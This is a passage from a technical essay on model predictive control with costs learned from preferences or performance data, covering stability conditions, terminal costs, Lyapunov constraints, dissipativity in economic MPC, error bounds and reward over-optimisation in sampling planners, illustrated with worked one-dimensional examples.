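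Suppose the score of a run is its largest distance from the target, which is a plausible way to judge a bumpy ride. A small network can compute this score exactly. Starting from 0.5, the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) reaches the target at 0 under the inputs −1 and 0, and stays at 0.5 under the inputs −0.5 and −0.5. Both runs score 0.5, because neither gets farther from the target than where it started. A controller that minimises this score may therefore hold the state at 0.5 forever, in which case the optimal score never falls.

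This score is convex and has its minimum at the target, so neither property is enough for convergence. Krupa and colleagues mention input-convex networks, whose structure makes the output convex in the input. For a linear system, that convexity lets a solver find the best plan reliably, but it does not make the closed loop stable.

Some scores that are not sums over steps can still guarantee stability, and settling time is one of them. If a plan settles after five steps, then once the first step has been applied, the rest settles after four. The shortest possible settling time therefore falls by one at every step, as long as the controller can hold the state near the target afterwards. A network that ranked every possible plan by settling time would choose the same inputs, so the same result would hold. Ranking most of the labelled runs correctly is not enough to guarantee this.

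An engineer who wants to keep the standard proof can apply the network to one step at a time and add up the results, for example with the stage cost

ℓ(x, u) = ε(|x|² + |u|²) + (n(x, u) − n(0, 0))²,

where n is the network and ε is a small positive number. This satisfies the first demand whatever weights the training chooses. The disadvantage is that the cost can no longer express preferences about a whole run, such as a low peak force, unless the engineer adds a state that records the peak so far. The second demand also remains open.

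A network cost usually also has many local minima, and a solver may stop at any of them. Sambharya, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*, point out that many stability proofs assume a globally optimal plan, which is often unrealistic. The descent proof only requires a new plan whose cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. The controller can meet this condition by starting the solver from the shifted plan and keeping that plan if the solver finds none with a lower cost. Sambharya and colleagues cite an earlier result by Scokaert and colleagues, in which a permitted plan and a falling cost are enough for stability, given suitable terminal conditions.

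### Two weights that rank three inputs alike

Even a cost with the right form can fail the second demand, and comparisons may give no sign of it. The following numbers are a worked illustration, not a published experiment. In the one-dimensional system, let MPC look one step ahead and minimise

x(t+1)² + r·u(t)².

The table compares the weights r = 0.25 and r = 2 for four inputs at x = 0.3.

| Input | Next state | Cost with r = 0.25 | Cost with r = 2 |
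|---|---|---|---|
| +x = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| −x = −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.113 | 0.270 |
| −1.5x = −0.45 | 0.15 | 0.073 | 0.428 |

Both weights, like every other weight between 0 and 3, rank the first three inputs in the same order, with −x best and +x worst. If a person had compared only these three inputs, all of these weights would have a label accuracy of 100%.

One-step MPC multiplies the state by 2r/(1 + r), as shown in the first section. This factor is 0.4 for r = 0.25 and 1.33 for r = 2. From a start at 0.5, the controller with r = 0.25 takes the state to 0.2, 0.08 and 0.032. The controller with r = 2 takes it to 0.67, 0.89 and then to the limit at 1, where it stays because −1 is the only permitted input.

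Comparing −x with −1.5x distinguishes the two weights, because −1.5x is better with r = 0.25 and −x is better with r = 2. In general, −1.5x is better if r is below 0.6, and the closed loop is stable if r is below 1. A preference for −1.5x therefore rules out the unstable weights, but a preference for −x doesn't determine stability, because some weights above 0.6 are stable and others are not.

The comparisons that best locate the boundary of stability are also the hardest to judge. A more precise test would compare −x with −1.1x, for which the dividing line is r = 0.90. But with r = 0.8, the costs of these two runs at x = 0.3 are 0.162 and 0.160. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each run would be preferred about half the time unless the scale of the cost were very large.

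The instability with r = 2 can occur even without a learning error. Someone's one-step judgements might follow exactly this formula, in which case the learned cost would equal the true cost. The state would still drift to its limit, because the controller accounts for only the first step.

### A terminal cost computed from the learned weights

In this example, the last predicted state has the cost x². To satisfy the second demand with the stage cost x² + ru², some input v would have to make

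(2x + v)² + rv² ≤ 0,

which is impossible anywhere but at the target. The demand therefore fails for r = 0.25 too, although that controller works. The two demands together are sufficient for stability but not necessary.

A larger terminal cost px² can satisfy the demand. With the best choice of v, the condition becomes

1 + 4pr/(p + r) ≤ p.

For r = 2, the condition holds for every p of at least 7.27. The smallest such p satisfies it with equality, which is the Riccati equation. For this p, px² is the exact cost of continuing forever with the best inputs if there are no limits. One-step MPC with this terminal cost applies u = −1.57x and multiplies the state by 0.43. At each step, the terminal cost falls from 7.27x² to 1.35x², and this drop of 5.92x² equals the stage cost.

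With several states and inputs, p becomes a matrix, which standard software can recompute from the learned Q and R after every fit. Learning the terminal cost separately is riskier. El Hasnaouy and colleagues fit a terminal matrix along with the other parameters and require it to be positive definite. That requirement is not sufficient, because a terminal weight of 1 is also positive and fails in this example.

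The repair also needs a terminal set. The local rule u = −1.57x stays within the input limit only when |x| is at most 0.64, so the last predicted state must lie between −0.64 and 0.64. A one-step plan can reach this interval only from starts within 0.82 of the target, and a five-step plan only from starts within 0.99. Without the terminal set, the one-step controller would also bring the state back from 0.9, so the requirement excludes some starts that the controller could handle.

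*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) avoids terminal conditions partly because of this loss of starting states and partly because a terminal cost makes it harder to estimate how far the closed-loop cost is from the infinite-horizon optimum. It instead uses a bound on the optimal cost to find a horizon long enough to guarantee stability.

A longer horizon also works in the example. With r = 2 and no special terminal cost, a two-step horizon multiplies the state by 0.71 near the target, and a three-step horizon by 0.49. But the horizon length needed depends on the cost. If a refit raised r from 2 to 5, the two-step controller would multiply the state by 1.07. An engineer who relies on the horizon must recheck it after each fit or choose it for the worst weights the fit may return.

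The terminal cost changes the learned ranking. At x = 0.3 with r = 2, the input −x originally cost less than −1.5x. With the Riccati terminal cost, −x costs 0.83 and −1.5x costs 0.57, which reverses the order. If a person had preferred −x in a one-step comparison, the controller would rank the two inputs the other way. This may well be what the person wants, since holding the state at 0.3 needs an input at every later step, which a one-step comparison leaves out. It is safer to show people runs long enough to include these later inputs.

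An engineer could also include the Riccati terminal cost in σ during the fit, recomputing it for each candidate r. The terminal weight is then always more than 3r, so −1.5x scores better than −x for every r. No value of r can reproduce a preference for −x, so label accuracy would drop, which would at least alert the engineer to the conflict.

### A separate function that must decrease

The other repair leaves the learned cost as it is and adds a constraint. The engineer chooses a function W that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that some known controller can always decrease. This is a control Lyapunov function. At every step, MPC must then choose an input for which

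W(next state) ≤ c·W(present state),

with c below 1. If the model is exact, W shrinks at least as fast as cᵗ over t steps, whatever the cost. Among the earlier work that Sambharya and colleagues review is a method of this type by Primbs and colleagues, which uses a known control Lyapunov function either as the terminal cost or as a constraint, and does not require an optimal plan.

In the one-dimensional system, take W = |x| and c = 0.9, so the constraint requires each step to reduce |x| to at most 0.9 times its current value. An allowed input can do this from any state with |x| ≤ 0.909. The next state is then closer to the target, so the constraint can also be met at the following step. With r = 0.25 the constraint changes nothing, because the controller already multiplies the state by 0.4. With r = 2, minimising the learned cost alone would multiply the state by 1.33, so the controller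 uses the closest permitted factor, 0.9.

| One-step controller with r = 2 | Factor per step | Steps from 0.5 to below 0.05 | Ranking of −x and −1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost alone | 1.33 | never | −x is better |
| With Riccati terminal cost | 0.43 | 3 | −1.5x is better |
| With decrease constraint | 0.90 | 22 | −x is not permitted |

The constraint removes some inputs but keeps the learned order of the rest. This helps if the engineer trusts the learned ranking and only wants to exclude instability. But when lowering the cost conflicts with meeting the constraint, the controller does the minimum that the constraint requires. Its speed then depends on c, which the engineer chose and which was not learned from preferences.

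Requiring a decrease at every step can also exclude good behaviour. A car may have to drive past a parking space before reversing into it, so its distance from the space first increases. A better choice of W can sometimes allow for this. *Economic MPC of Nonlinear Systems with Non-Monotonic Lyapunov Functions* (2017), which applies its method to heating and air conditioning, requires a decrease only every few steps. Such a rule could let a room drift away from its target temperature while electricity is expensive, as long as the controller brought it back in time.

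### How much an approximate cost can lose

A stable controller may still perform badly on the true cost. To bound the loss, suppose that the learned stage cost ℓ̂ is within a fraction η of the true stage cost ℓ at every allowed state and input:

(1 − η)ℓ(x, u) ≤ ℓ̂(x, u) ≤ (1 + η)ℓ(x, u).

Suppose also that the terminal costs satisfy the same inequalities, that η is below 1, and that the learned costs meet both demands of the descent proof. Let V be the optimal value for an MPC that uses the true costs with the same model, horizon, limits and terminal set, and let V̂ be the optimal value for the learned costs. The bound takes three steps:

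1. By the descent proof, the closed loop's total learned cost is at most V̂(x(0)).
2. The plan that is best for the true cost is also permitted for the learned-cost controller, and its learned cost is at most (1 + η)V(x(0)). So V̂(x(0)) is no larger than that.
3. The closed loop's total true cost is at most its total learned cost divided by 1 − η.

Together these give

total true cost ≤ (1 + η)/(1 − η) · V(x(0)).

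The factor is 1.02 for η = 0.01, 1.22 for η = 0.1 and 3 for η = 0.5. It multiplies the predicted cost of the true-cost controller's first plan. That controller's closed-loop cost may be lower than this prediction, so the ratio of the two controllers' closed-loop costs can be larger than the factor.

Multiplying the learned cost by a positive constant does not change the controller, so an engineer can choose the scale that makes η smallest. Suppose the true weight in the one-dimensional system is r = 2 and the fit gives 2.4, and each controller uses its own Riccati terminal cost. The learned costs are then between 1 and 1.2 times the true ones. Dividing them by 1.1 gives η = 1/11 and a bound of 1.2.

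The actual loss is far smaller than the bound. As long as no limit interferes, the learned controller's total true cost from a start at x is 7.276x², about 0.02% above the optimum of 7.275x², because small changes near the best input make very little difference to the cost. The bound also has to cover less favourable cases. For example, if two plans have true costs of 1 and 1.22 and η is 0.1, the learned cost can be 1.1 for both, and the controller may choose the worse one.

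Label accuracy does not give η, because it is measured on a finite set of runs and η must hold at every allowed state and input. In the two-weight example, a learned weight of 0.25 ranks +x, 0 and −x perfectly when the true weight is 2. But the ratio of the two stage costs varies from 1/8 to 1, so the smallest possible η is 7/9 and the bound is a factor of 8. Similarly, in the three-block experiment, the slightly more accurate of two learned costs led to about twice as much excess true cost as the other.

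Rankings contain no direct information about ratios. Squaring every run's total cost would leave all rankings unchanged but turn a ratio of 2 into 4. The shifts of cost between time steps described earlier also leave the rankings unchanged. If they make the stage cost negative at some state, no η below 1 is possible.

Near the target, the true cost is almost zero, so even a small absolute error in the network is a large relative error. Suppose the learned stage cost can be too low by 0.01 but still meets the second demand. The optimal learned cost is then guaranteed to fall only while the true stage cost is above 0.01. The proof therefore shows that the state approaches a region around the target, but not necessarily the target itself.

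Well-chosen comparisons can supply η if the form of the cost is known. In the one-dimensional system, a preference for −x over 0 implies that r is below 3, and a preference for −x over −1.5x implies that r is above 0.6. Choosing r = 1.34, with the matching Riccati terminal cost, then guarantees a factor of at most 2.24 as long as no limits are active. The guarantee requires error-free answers and a true cost of the form x² + ru². No similarly short list of decisive comparisons is known for a neural network with dozens of weights.

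The bound also assumes an exact model. Moldenhauer and colleagues study the opposite case, where the quadratic cost is known but the model is wrong. Their model must be exact at the target, and its error elsewhere may grow in proportion to the size of the state and input. They use the model's optimal cost as a Lyapunov function for the real system to derive stability conditions and a bound on the extra cost. Their conditions hold for every horizon length, whereas earlier ones got worse as the horizon grew.

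They add that the results can be adapted to other stage costs that lie between two quadratic functions. The network cost with the ε term above could meet this condition. An engineer with both a learned cost and an imperfect model would still have to combine this result with the η bound and know the sizes of both errors.

### Neural costs tuned under a stability test

Two studies of a simulated double pendulum test stability instead of guaranteeing it through the form of the cost. The controller must bring the pendulum's two one-metre links upright and keep them there. It acts every 0.05 seconds by accelerating the first link at its base.

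In both studies, the stage cost is a quadratic function plus a small neural network n:

ℓ(x, u) = quadratic cost + n(x) − n(x_d),

where x_d is the upright position. Subtracting n(x_d) makes the cost zero at the target but not positive around it. Very close to the target, the quadratic part is much smaller than the network's slope, so the total is usually negative on one side. In one dimension, adding 0.1x to x² moves the minimum from x = 0 to x = −0.05, where the cost is −0.0025. The first demand therefore fails for almost any choice of network weights. The terminal cost comes from a Riccati equation for the quadratic part and stays fixed, so the second demand can fail too.

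Bayesian optimisation chooses the weights, as in the driving studies, but no passenger is involved. After each run, the algorithm receives a performance score, which is a weighted sum of the squared deviations of the states and inputs from their targets. The data in both studies are therefore measured performance, not preferences.

Hirt, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-informed Bayesian Optimization for MPC Cost Function Learning*, first tried 400 settings of a network with 31 parameters without using information about stability. Many of the runs diverged or settled in the wrong position. Hirt and colleagues suggest that the runs that settled wrongly may have done so because the solver stopped at local optima, since the modified cost is not guaranteed to be convex. The best setting brought the pendulum upright with less overshoot than the purely quadratic cost, but took longer.

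They then added two measurements to each run to check whether V was positive and whether it fell from each state to the next. V is the optimal cost, which the MPC already computes, so these are the Lyapunov conditions from the descent proof, checked on the recorded run. The prediction model was deliberately wrong, with links of 1.2 metres instead of 1 and incorrect masses. The search tried 300 settings of a network with 61 parameters, and the best controller met both conditions along its run.

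Many of the earlier trials did not meet the stability condition. The search began with ten random settings, none of which had to be stable, and it could accept a violation in exchange for better performance. Hirt and colleagues point out that a run can be stable even if V is not a Lyapunov function for it. Requiring V in particular to decrease may therefore reject good controllers.

The second study, by Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024), in *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control*, replaces V with a direct test of the motion. At step k, the distance from the target must be at most

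max(ρχᵏ·d₀, ν),

where d₀ is the initial distance, χ is below 1, and ρ and ν are positive numbers chosen in advance. The permitted distance shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches ν, and the state may then move about within that radius. This is called practical stability, and it suits a network cost whose minimum is slightly off target.

The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the margin by which each run passed or failed. It tries a new setting only if the predicted margin minus β standard deviations is positive, so a larger β makes the search more cautious. Hirt and colleagues used a network with 43 parameters, gave the algorithm 100 safe settings to start from, and ran 400 trials for each of two values of β.

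| β | Failure probability assumed | Runs that failed the test | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 26 of 400 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 3 of 400 | 0.75% |

The paper gives the second observed rate as 0.005 (0.5%), which would be two runs instead of three. The count or the rate is probably a mistake, but the rate is well below 4.6% either way.

These low counts are not strong evidence for the theorem behind the method. The theorem requires a β for which the Gaussian process's error bounds hold at all settings at once. Hirt and colleagues instead took their failure probabilities from the normal distribution for simplicity, noting that rigorous values of β are often overly conservative. They say failures were few partly because the search also tries settings well inside the safe region. They also widened the permitted range of network weights only gradually.

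The test also covers less than the definition of stability requires. Practical stability must hold from every initial position in a region and for all future time, while each trial is a finite run from one position. A controller that passes could still fail from an untested position or in a longer run.

Sambharya and colleagues check a finished controller more thoroughly by searching for the worst case over a set of initial states and every input that an imperfect solver might return. If the worst case meets a condition for exponential stability, the search gives a computer-assisted proof for every initial state in the set. The search runs before the controller is in use, so it doesn't have to be fast. They apply the method to quadratic costs. For a neural cost, the search would also have to include the network's optimality conditions.

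Hirt and colleagues' method could be adapted to learn from preferences without changing the stability test, because the test depends only on the recorded states. A person's comparisons would replace the performance score. With 43 parameters and 400 trials, however, the person would have to make hundreds of comparisons. The preference-based tuning studies described earlier adjusted between two and five parameters.

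## Economic control: when the learned cost favours another resting point

The stability proofs so far assume that the stage cost is lowest at the target, but a cost learned without restrictions may have its minimum elsewhere. The small network in the pendulum studies moved the minimum slightly off the upright position, and a cost fitted to people's judgements could move it much further.

Economic MPC drops this assumption. Its stage cost might be the energy a plant uses or the negative of its profit, and nobody decides in advance where the plant should settle. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (Müller, 2019) surveys the conditions for finding the lowest-cost way to run such a system and for proving that the closed loop converges to it. The same theory applies to a learned cost, but the behaviour that minimises it may not be what the person wanted.

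### A cost that is lowest where the system cannot stay

Take the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) again, with x and u between −1 and 1. Suppose the person wants the state at 0 and the true stage cost is x² + 0.1u², but the fit has returned

ℓ̂(x, u) = (x − 0.2)² + 0.1u².

This cost is zero at x = 0.2 with u = 0, but the system cannot stay there, because its state doubles without an input. It can rest only at a steady state, where the input keeps the state unchanged, which here requires u = −x. Resting at x costs (x − 0.2)² + 0.1x² per step, with a minimum of 0.0036 at x = 0.182. Resting at 0 costs 0.04 per step, eleven times as much.

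A controller that minimises ℓ̂ can therefore lower its cost by leaving the target. But the standard proof cannot show where it will settle, because the stage cost at x = 0.2 with u = 0 is lower than at the best steady state.

### The storage function and the rotated cost

Write x* and u* for the best steady state and its input, and ℓ* for its stage cost. A system is strictly dissipative if there is a function λ of the state, the storage function, for which

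L(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) − ℓ* + λ(x) − λ(f(x, u)) ≥ ρ(|x − x*|)

at every allowed state and input. Here ρ is zero at zero and increases without bound, and λ must be bounded below. L is the rotated cost.

Müller describes λ as a generalised energy. The inequality allows a step to cost less than ℓ* only if the stored energy falls by more than the saving. Since λ is bounded below, the system cannot make such savings indefinitely.

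In the example, λ(x) = −0.0364x works. The step from x = 0.2 with u = 0 saves 0.0036 compared with resting at x*, but it takes the state to 0.4 and lowers λ by 0.0073. Inserting this λ into the definition gives

L(x, u) = (x − 0.182)² + 0.1(u + 0.182)²,

which is zero at the best steady state and positive everywhere else.

The value 0.0364 is the size of a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best steady cost would rise if something pushed the state upwards at every step. Müller reports that, under a mild technical condition, a linear storage function always exists for linear systems with convex limits and a strictly convex stage cost. A learned quadratic cost with positive definite weights therefore passes the test, even if its centre is also fitted. A neural network cost has no such guarantee, and a storage function for it may be hard to find.

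To get from L to a proof of stability, suppose first that every plan must end exactly at x*. Adding up L along a plan of N steps gives

sum of L = sum of ℓ − Nℓ* + λ(x₀) − λ(x_N).

Every plan the controller may choose starts at the present state x₀ and ends at x*, so the two sums differ by a constant and the same plan minimises both. The descent proof of the previous section then applies to L, so the optimal rotated cost is a Lyapunov function and x* is asymptotically stable. Müller notes that later work extended the argument to a terminal set with a terminal cost.

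In one example, a one-step controller takes its terminal cost from the Riccati equation for L, with λ subtracted to undo the rotation, and its last predicted state must lie between −0.45 and 0.62. At each step, the state's distance from 0.182 shrinks to 14% of its previous value. From 0.5, the state moves to 0.225, 0.188 and 0.183. From 0, it moves to 0.157, 0.178 and 0.181. The controller respects its limits and is asymptotically stable, but at 0.182 instead of 0, the point the person wanted.

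In the run that starts from 0, the optimal cost without the rotation rises slightly at the third step. Hirt and colleagues checked their pendulum controller by testing whether its own optimal cost fell from each state to the next. A similar check would reject this controller even though it is stable.

### Low average cost does not require convergence

A weaker guarantee needs no storage function. If each plan must end at x*, the next plan can reuse the remaining inputs and then rest there for one step. The new optimal cost therefore satisfies

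V(x(t+1)) ≤ V(x(t)) − ℓ(x(t), u(t)) + ℓ*.

Adding this up over T steps and dividing by T shows that the average stage cost is at most ℓ* plus (V(x(0)) − V(x(T)))/T. When the states and inputs are bounded and the cost is continuous, V is bounded, so the last term tends to zero as T grows. In the long run, the closed loop's average stage cost is therefore no higher than that of resting at the best steady state. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* proves a version of this for costs that depend only on the input, and credits the general result to Angeli and colleagues (2011).

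The argument does not prove that the system comes to rest. Suppose the learned cost is x² − 0.2u², which mildly rewards large inputs. An unrestricted fit could produce this cost if the better runs in the data happened to use more input. The best steady state is still 0, with cost 0. But with a horizon of three steps and plans that must end at 0, the controller takes the state from 0.1 to −0.275, 0.319, −0.330 and 0.332. The state approaches a permanent oscillation between 1/3 and −1/3, with the full permitted input used at every step. The average cost is −0.089, which is below the steady-state cost of 0, so the guarantee holds, but the behaviour is useless to someone who wanted the state at 0.

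No storage function λ exists for this cost. The state returns to its starting value after one full swing, and λ would too. Strict dissipativity would therefore require the swing to cost more than resting, but it does not. Müller explains that, conversely, if a controllability condition holds and no behaviour has a lower average cost than the best steady state, the system must be dissipative, though not necessarily strictly.

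Some systems run best in a cycle. For these, Müller reports that the usual controller, which replans after every step, may not converge to the best cycle. The available guarantees generally require the controller to apply a full cycle of inputs before replanning.

Terminal conditions also affect the average cost. The next table uses the learned cost (x − 0.2)² + 0.1u² from the start of the section. In the first four rows, the controller has no terminal cost, terminal set or terminal point, like the three-block controllers of Krupa and colleagues.

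| Controller | Resting state | Learned cost per step | True cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1 | 1 (from positive starts) | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| Horizon 2 | 0.222 | 0.0054 | 0.054 |
| Horizon 3 | 0.187 | 0.0037 | 0.038 |
| Horizon 4 | 0.183 | 0.0036 | 0.037 |
| With terminal conditions | 0.182 | 0.0036 | 0.036 |

With a longer horizon, the controller settles closer to x*, the best steady state for the learned cost. This is typical of strictly dissipative problems, whose long optimal plans stay near x* for most of their length and leave it only towards the end. Economists call this behaviour a turnpike. Without terminal conditions, the proofs usually establish only practical stability around x*.

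A terminal point also has a drawback if learning continues while the controller runs. For the heating controller, the cost could change at any time without affecting the constraint guarantee, because no constraint depended on the cost. Here, the terminal point comes from the learned cost. With a horizon of one step, the input 0.98 takes the state from −0.4 to the terminal point 0.182. If a new fit moves the best steady state to 0.3, reaching it would take an input of 1.1, which is outside the limits, so the optimisation has no solution.

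Köhler and colleagues describe the same danger when operators change a setpoint while the system is running. One remedy is to optimise over an artificial reference that the system can reach. An engineer could also keep the old cost until the new terminal point is reachable.

### A bound for costs that are wrong by at most ε

The multiplicative η bound of the previous section does not apply here, because at the target the true cost is 0 and the learned cost is 0.04. An additive error still gives a bound. Suppose that the learned and true stage costs differ by at most ε at every allowed state and input, and that the MPC uses the learned cost with terminal conditions that give the average-cost guarantee. Then:

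1. The long-run average true cost is at most the average learned cost plus ε.
2. The average learned cost is at most the learned cost of the steady state that is best for it.
3. That steady state has a learned cost no higher than that of the true best steady state.
4. The learned cost of the true best steady state is at most its true cost plus ε.

The average true cost therefore exceeds that of the true best steady state by at most 2ε. None of these steps requires dissipativity or a positive stage cost, so the bound also covers learned costs that make the system cycle. But it excludes the cost incurred before the system reaches its long-run behaviour. It also compares the controller only with the best steady state, and an ideal controller could do better than that steady state if a cycle has a lower average true cost.

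In the example, the learned cost minus the true cost is 0.04 − 0.4x, which ranges from −0.36 to 0.44. Subtracting 0.04 from the learned cost does not change any plan and reduces ε to 0.4, so the bound is 0.8. This is about 22 times the actual excess of 0.036, which is the true cost of resting at 0.182. A controller that rested at 0.85, close to the limit, would also satisfy the bound.

The bound is so loose mainly because ε has to cover states that the controller never visits in the long run. The four steps use the error only at 0.182, where the system ends up, and at 0, the true best steady state. At 0.182 the true cost is higher than the learned cost by 0.033, and at 0 it is lower by 0.04. These errors add up to a bound of 0.073, only twice the actual excess. Strict dissipativity identifies where the system will end up before anyone runs it, so an engineer can concentrate on checking the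 learned cost near that point instead of everywhere.

Shifting cost between time steps with a storage function can sometimes reduce ε, since the shifts cancel in a long-run average. But the shift is zero at a steady state, and the largest errors in the example occur at the steady states x = 1 and x = −1, so no shift can bring ε below 0.4.

### What comparisons reveal about the resting point

Rotation shifts cost between time steps, as in the first section, but without the matching change to the terminal cost. For two runs with the same start and length, it therefore changes the difference in cost only through the values of λ at the two final states. In the example, this change is 0.0364 times the distance between those states, or at most 0.073. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a change of 0.073 turns a 50% preference into 52%. The effect disappears if both runs end at the same state or if the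 fitted cost includes a free term for the final state.

An engineer can use this freedom to fit the rotated form directly, for example

q(x − c)² + r(u + c)²,

with q and r positive and c learned. This is positive away from its own steady state, so the standard stability theory applies as soon as suitable terminal conditions are added. The fit also returns the resting point c as a number that the engineer can check. If the target is known, setting c = 0 rules out the error in the example. But a person who really prefers 0.18 would then get a controller that goes to 0, and perhaps only an unexpectedly low label accuracy would reveal it.

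This ambiguity does not extend to the resting point, because a mistaken centre changes the cost of every step spent at rest. Consider two runs from the same start, one that settles at 0 and one that settles at 0.182. Each step at rest adds 0.036 to the difference between their total costs, in favour of 0 under the true cost and in favour of 0.182 under the learned cost. If we ignore the first few steps and take these costs at face value, the person would prefer the run that rests at 0 in 59% of judgements after ten steps at rest, and in 95% after 81. People may well judge long runs differently, but runs that stop before the system settles are a poor way to learn where it should settle.

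### Stable controllers from arbitrary costs

Requiring a positive-definite stage cost need not rule out good controllers whose cost has another form, as Gros and Zanon (2019) show in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the stage cost with its rotated version and add λ(x₀), a cost on the current state. This term cannot affect the choice of input, but it lets the controller's optimal value match the original cost.

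Their lemma shows that the rotated stage cost is positive definite if a suitable storage function exists. They conclude that an MPC with a positive-definite stage cost can represent any stabilising optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an input to each state. To get from stability to a storage function, they use an earlier result that requires controllability and an optimal steady state that is not on the limits. The chosen family of costs must also contain the right one.

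Gros and Zanon do not discuss comparisons, but their work is closely related to preference learning. Their reinforcement learning algorithm can learn λ because it receives a numerical cost after each step, but comparisons from a common starting state give no information about the term λ(x₀).

The test case was a simulated evaporator, with an economic cost for steam, cooling water and pumping. The learned stage cost remained positive definite, but reversing the modification to recover the economic cost gave an indefinite function, meaning one that is positive in some directions and negative in others. The controller cost about 7% less to run than one tuned in advance from the same economic cost, because it adapted to random variations that the model left out. When the simulation matched the model exactly, learning barely changed the parameters.

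Gros and Zanon also prove that a modified cost can, in principle, compensate for a wrong model and produce the best policy for the real system. But their stability result applies to the model. In one of their examples, the real state stays constant without an input, while the model predicts that it doubles. The best policy for the real system is u = −0.5x, which halves the state at every step. In the model, the same policy makes the state grow by half at every step, so a controller designed to be stable for the model cannot apply it.

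Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021), in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC*, restrict the learning algorithm to parameters that meet the two stability conditions used in the descent proof. If the unconstrained optimal policy is stabilising and the family of costs is rich enough, learning can still find it. Otherwise, learning should find the best stabilising policy. They add that the constraints may also exclude some stabilising policies.

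One of their tests uses the same system as the running example, with the cost x² + u² and a discount factor γ that multiplies the weight of each later step. A feedback u = −Kx stabilises the system only if K lies between 1 and 3. For γ below one third, the best K without a stability constraint is below 1. At γ = 0.1 it is 0.27, and the state grows by 73% per step because the discounted cost gives little weight to later growth. A cost learned from a person who judges only the beginning of each run could have the same flaw.

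With the constraint, learning at γ = 0.1 brought K close to 1 as the horizon increased. At K = 1 the state would not move, so the learned controller is only just stable. The constraint prevents divergence, but the learned cost still pushes the controller towards the slowest convergence the constraint permits.

Another test used a chemical reactor for which varying the flow periodically is cheaper than the best steady state. Zanon and colleagues required the controller to settle at that steady state anyway. They set a minimum of 0.0001 for the eigenvalues of the learned stage-cost matrix, which measure how strongly it penalises deviations in different directions. Two of the three eigenvalues ended up at the minimum, and the third was 31.5. Learned weights that end up at a stability constraint like this are a reason to check whether the data favour a different way of running the plant from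 the one the constraint imposes.

### Random disturbances and costs that ignore the state

When random disturbances never stop, the state cannot settle at a single point. *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (Schießl, Selder and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the best steady state with a stationary process, whose states keep changing but always follow the same probability distribution. The controller minimises the expected cost, and the paper's version of strict dissipativity penalises distance from this process.

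The theorem's guarantee depends on how the distance between the state and the best process is measured. With one measure, the state stays close to the best process under the same disturbances. A weaker measure guarantees only that the two have similar distributions, so the controller visits the right states about as often as it should, though perhaps at different times. Another compares only average magnitudes, so it treats a state near 0.182 the same as one near −0.182.

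The theorems establish practical stability and near-optimal average cost without terminal conditions. They assume that the system can reach the stationary process at a bounded extra cost and that the optimal cost varies almost continuously near that process. The constraints apply only to the inputs, so the theorems do not guarantee that the state stays within its limits.

In the running example, a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 would make the state fluctuate around 0.182 and raise the learned cost per step from 0.0036 to 0.0071, as long as no limit interferes. No controller could avoid this increase, so the fair benchmark for a learned cost is the best stationary process. The 2ε argument still holds with this benchmark and an extra term for the finite horizon.

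If the learned cost ignores the state, many steady states can be equally good. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* studies water networks, where the cost of pumping depends on the flows but not on how full the tanks are. In a tank whose level changes only through the input, with dynamics x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and cost u², every level is an equally good steady state. The paper therefore requires each plan to end in the set of best steady states and measures dissipativity by the distance from that set, so the theory does not specify a particular level.

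To select one resting point, the paper adds a small penalty εx² to the stage cost, where ε is now the weight of the penalty. If the new problem is strictly dissipative and each plan ends at the problem's best steady state, that state is asymptotically stable. The original cost of resting rises by at most ε times the largest permitted x². In the simple tank it doesn't rise, because resting at level 0 has the same original cost as resting at any other level.

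Comparisons based only on energy bills could produce a learned cost of this kind. The penalty would make the tank settle at a definite level, but the engineer would have set that level by choosing the penalty's centre, since the comparisons contained no information about the tank's level.

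## Simulated walkers and a robot arm: planning against a learned reward

The performance bounds in the last two sections need a limit on the learned cost's error at every allowed state and input, which nobody can measure for a neural network. The network's average error on labelled data is a poor substitute, because a planner picks the plans with the best scores, and the network tends to overrate those plans. Searching harder can then make the true objective worse, which is called over-optimisation. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of learned scores, describes research on how far a policy can be optimised against such a score as still "largely undeveloped" in robotics.

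In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the effect for planners that use rewards learned from human preferences. For a reward, unlike a cost, higher is better.

### Planning by sampling

Many MPC solvers improve a plan by following the gradient of its cost. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead simulates many random plans and averages them, giving better plans more weight. Because it needs no gradients, it can handle neural networks and robots that come into contact with objects. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car fast around a dirt track. A graphics processor can simulate 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second.

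The planner that Bakshi and Bose tested does the following at every control step:

1. A cloned policy, which is a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, supplies a plan of 20 inputs.
2. The planner makes 256 copies of this plan, adds random noise to every input and clips the results to the input limits.
3. It simulates each copy from the current state and adds up the learned reward over the 20 steps. This total is the plan's score Ĵ.
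4. It weights each plan in proportion to exp(Ĵ/λ), averages the plans with these weights and applies the first input of the average.

The temperature λ sets how strongly the planner optimizes the score. If three plans score 0, 1 and 2, a temperature of 3 gives them weights of 23%, 32% and 45%. At a temperature of 1 the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%, and at 0.01 the best plan gets nearly all the weight. Sampling more plans also strengthens the optimization, because the best plan in a larger sample usually scores higher.

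In the main experiments, the planner simulated its plans with the exact dynamics, so any difference between planning with the learned reward and planning with the true reward comes from the learned reward.

### The tasks and the labels

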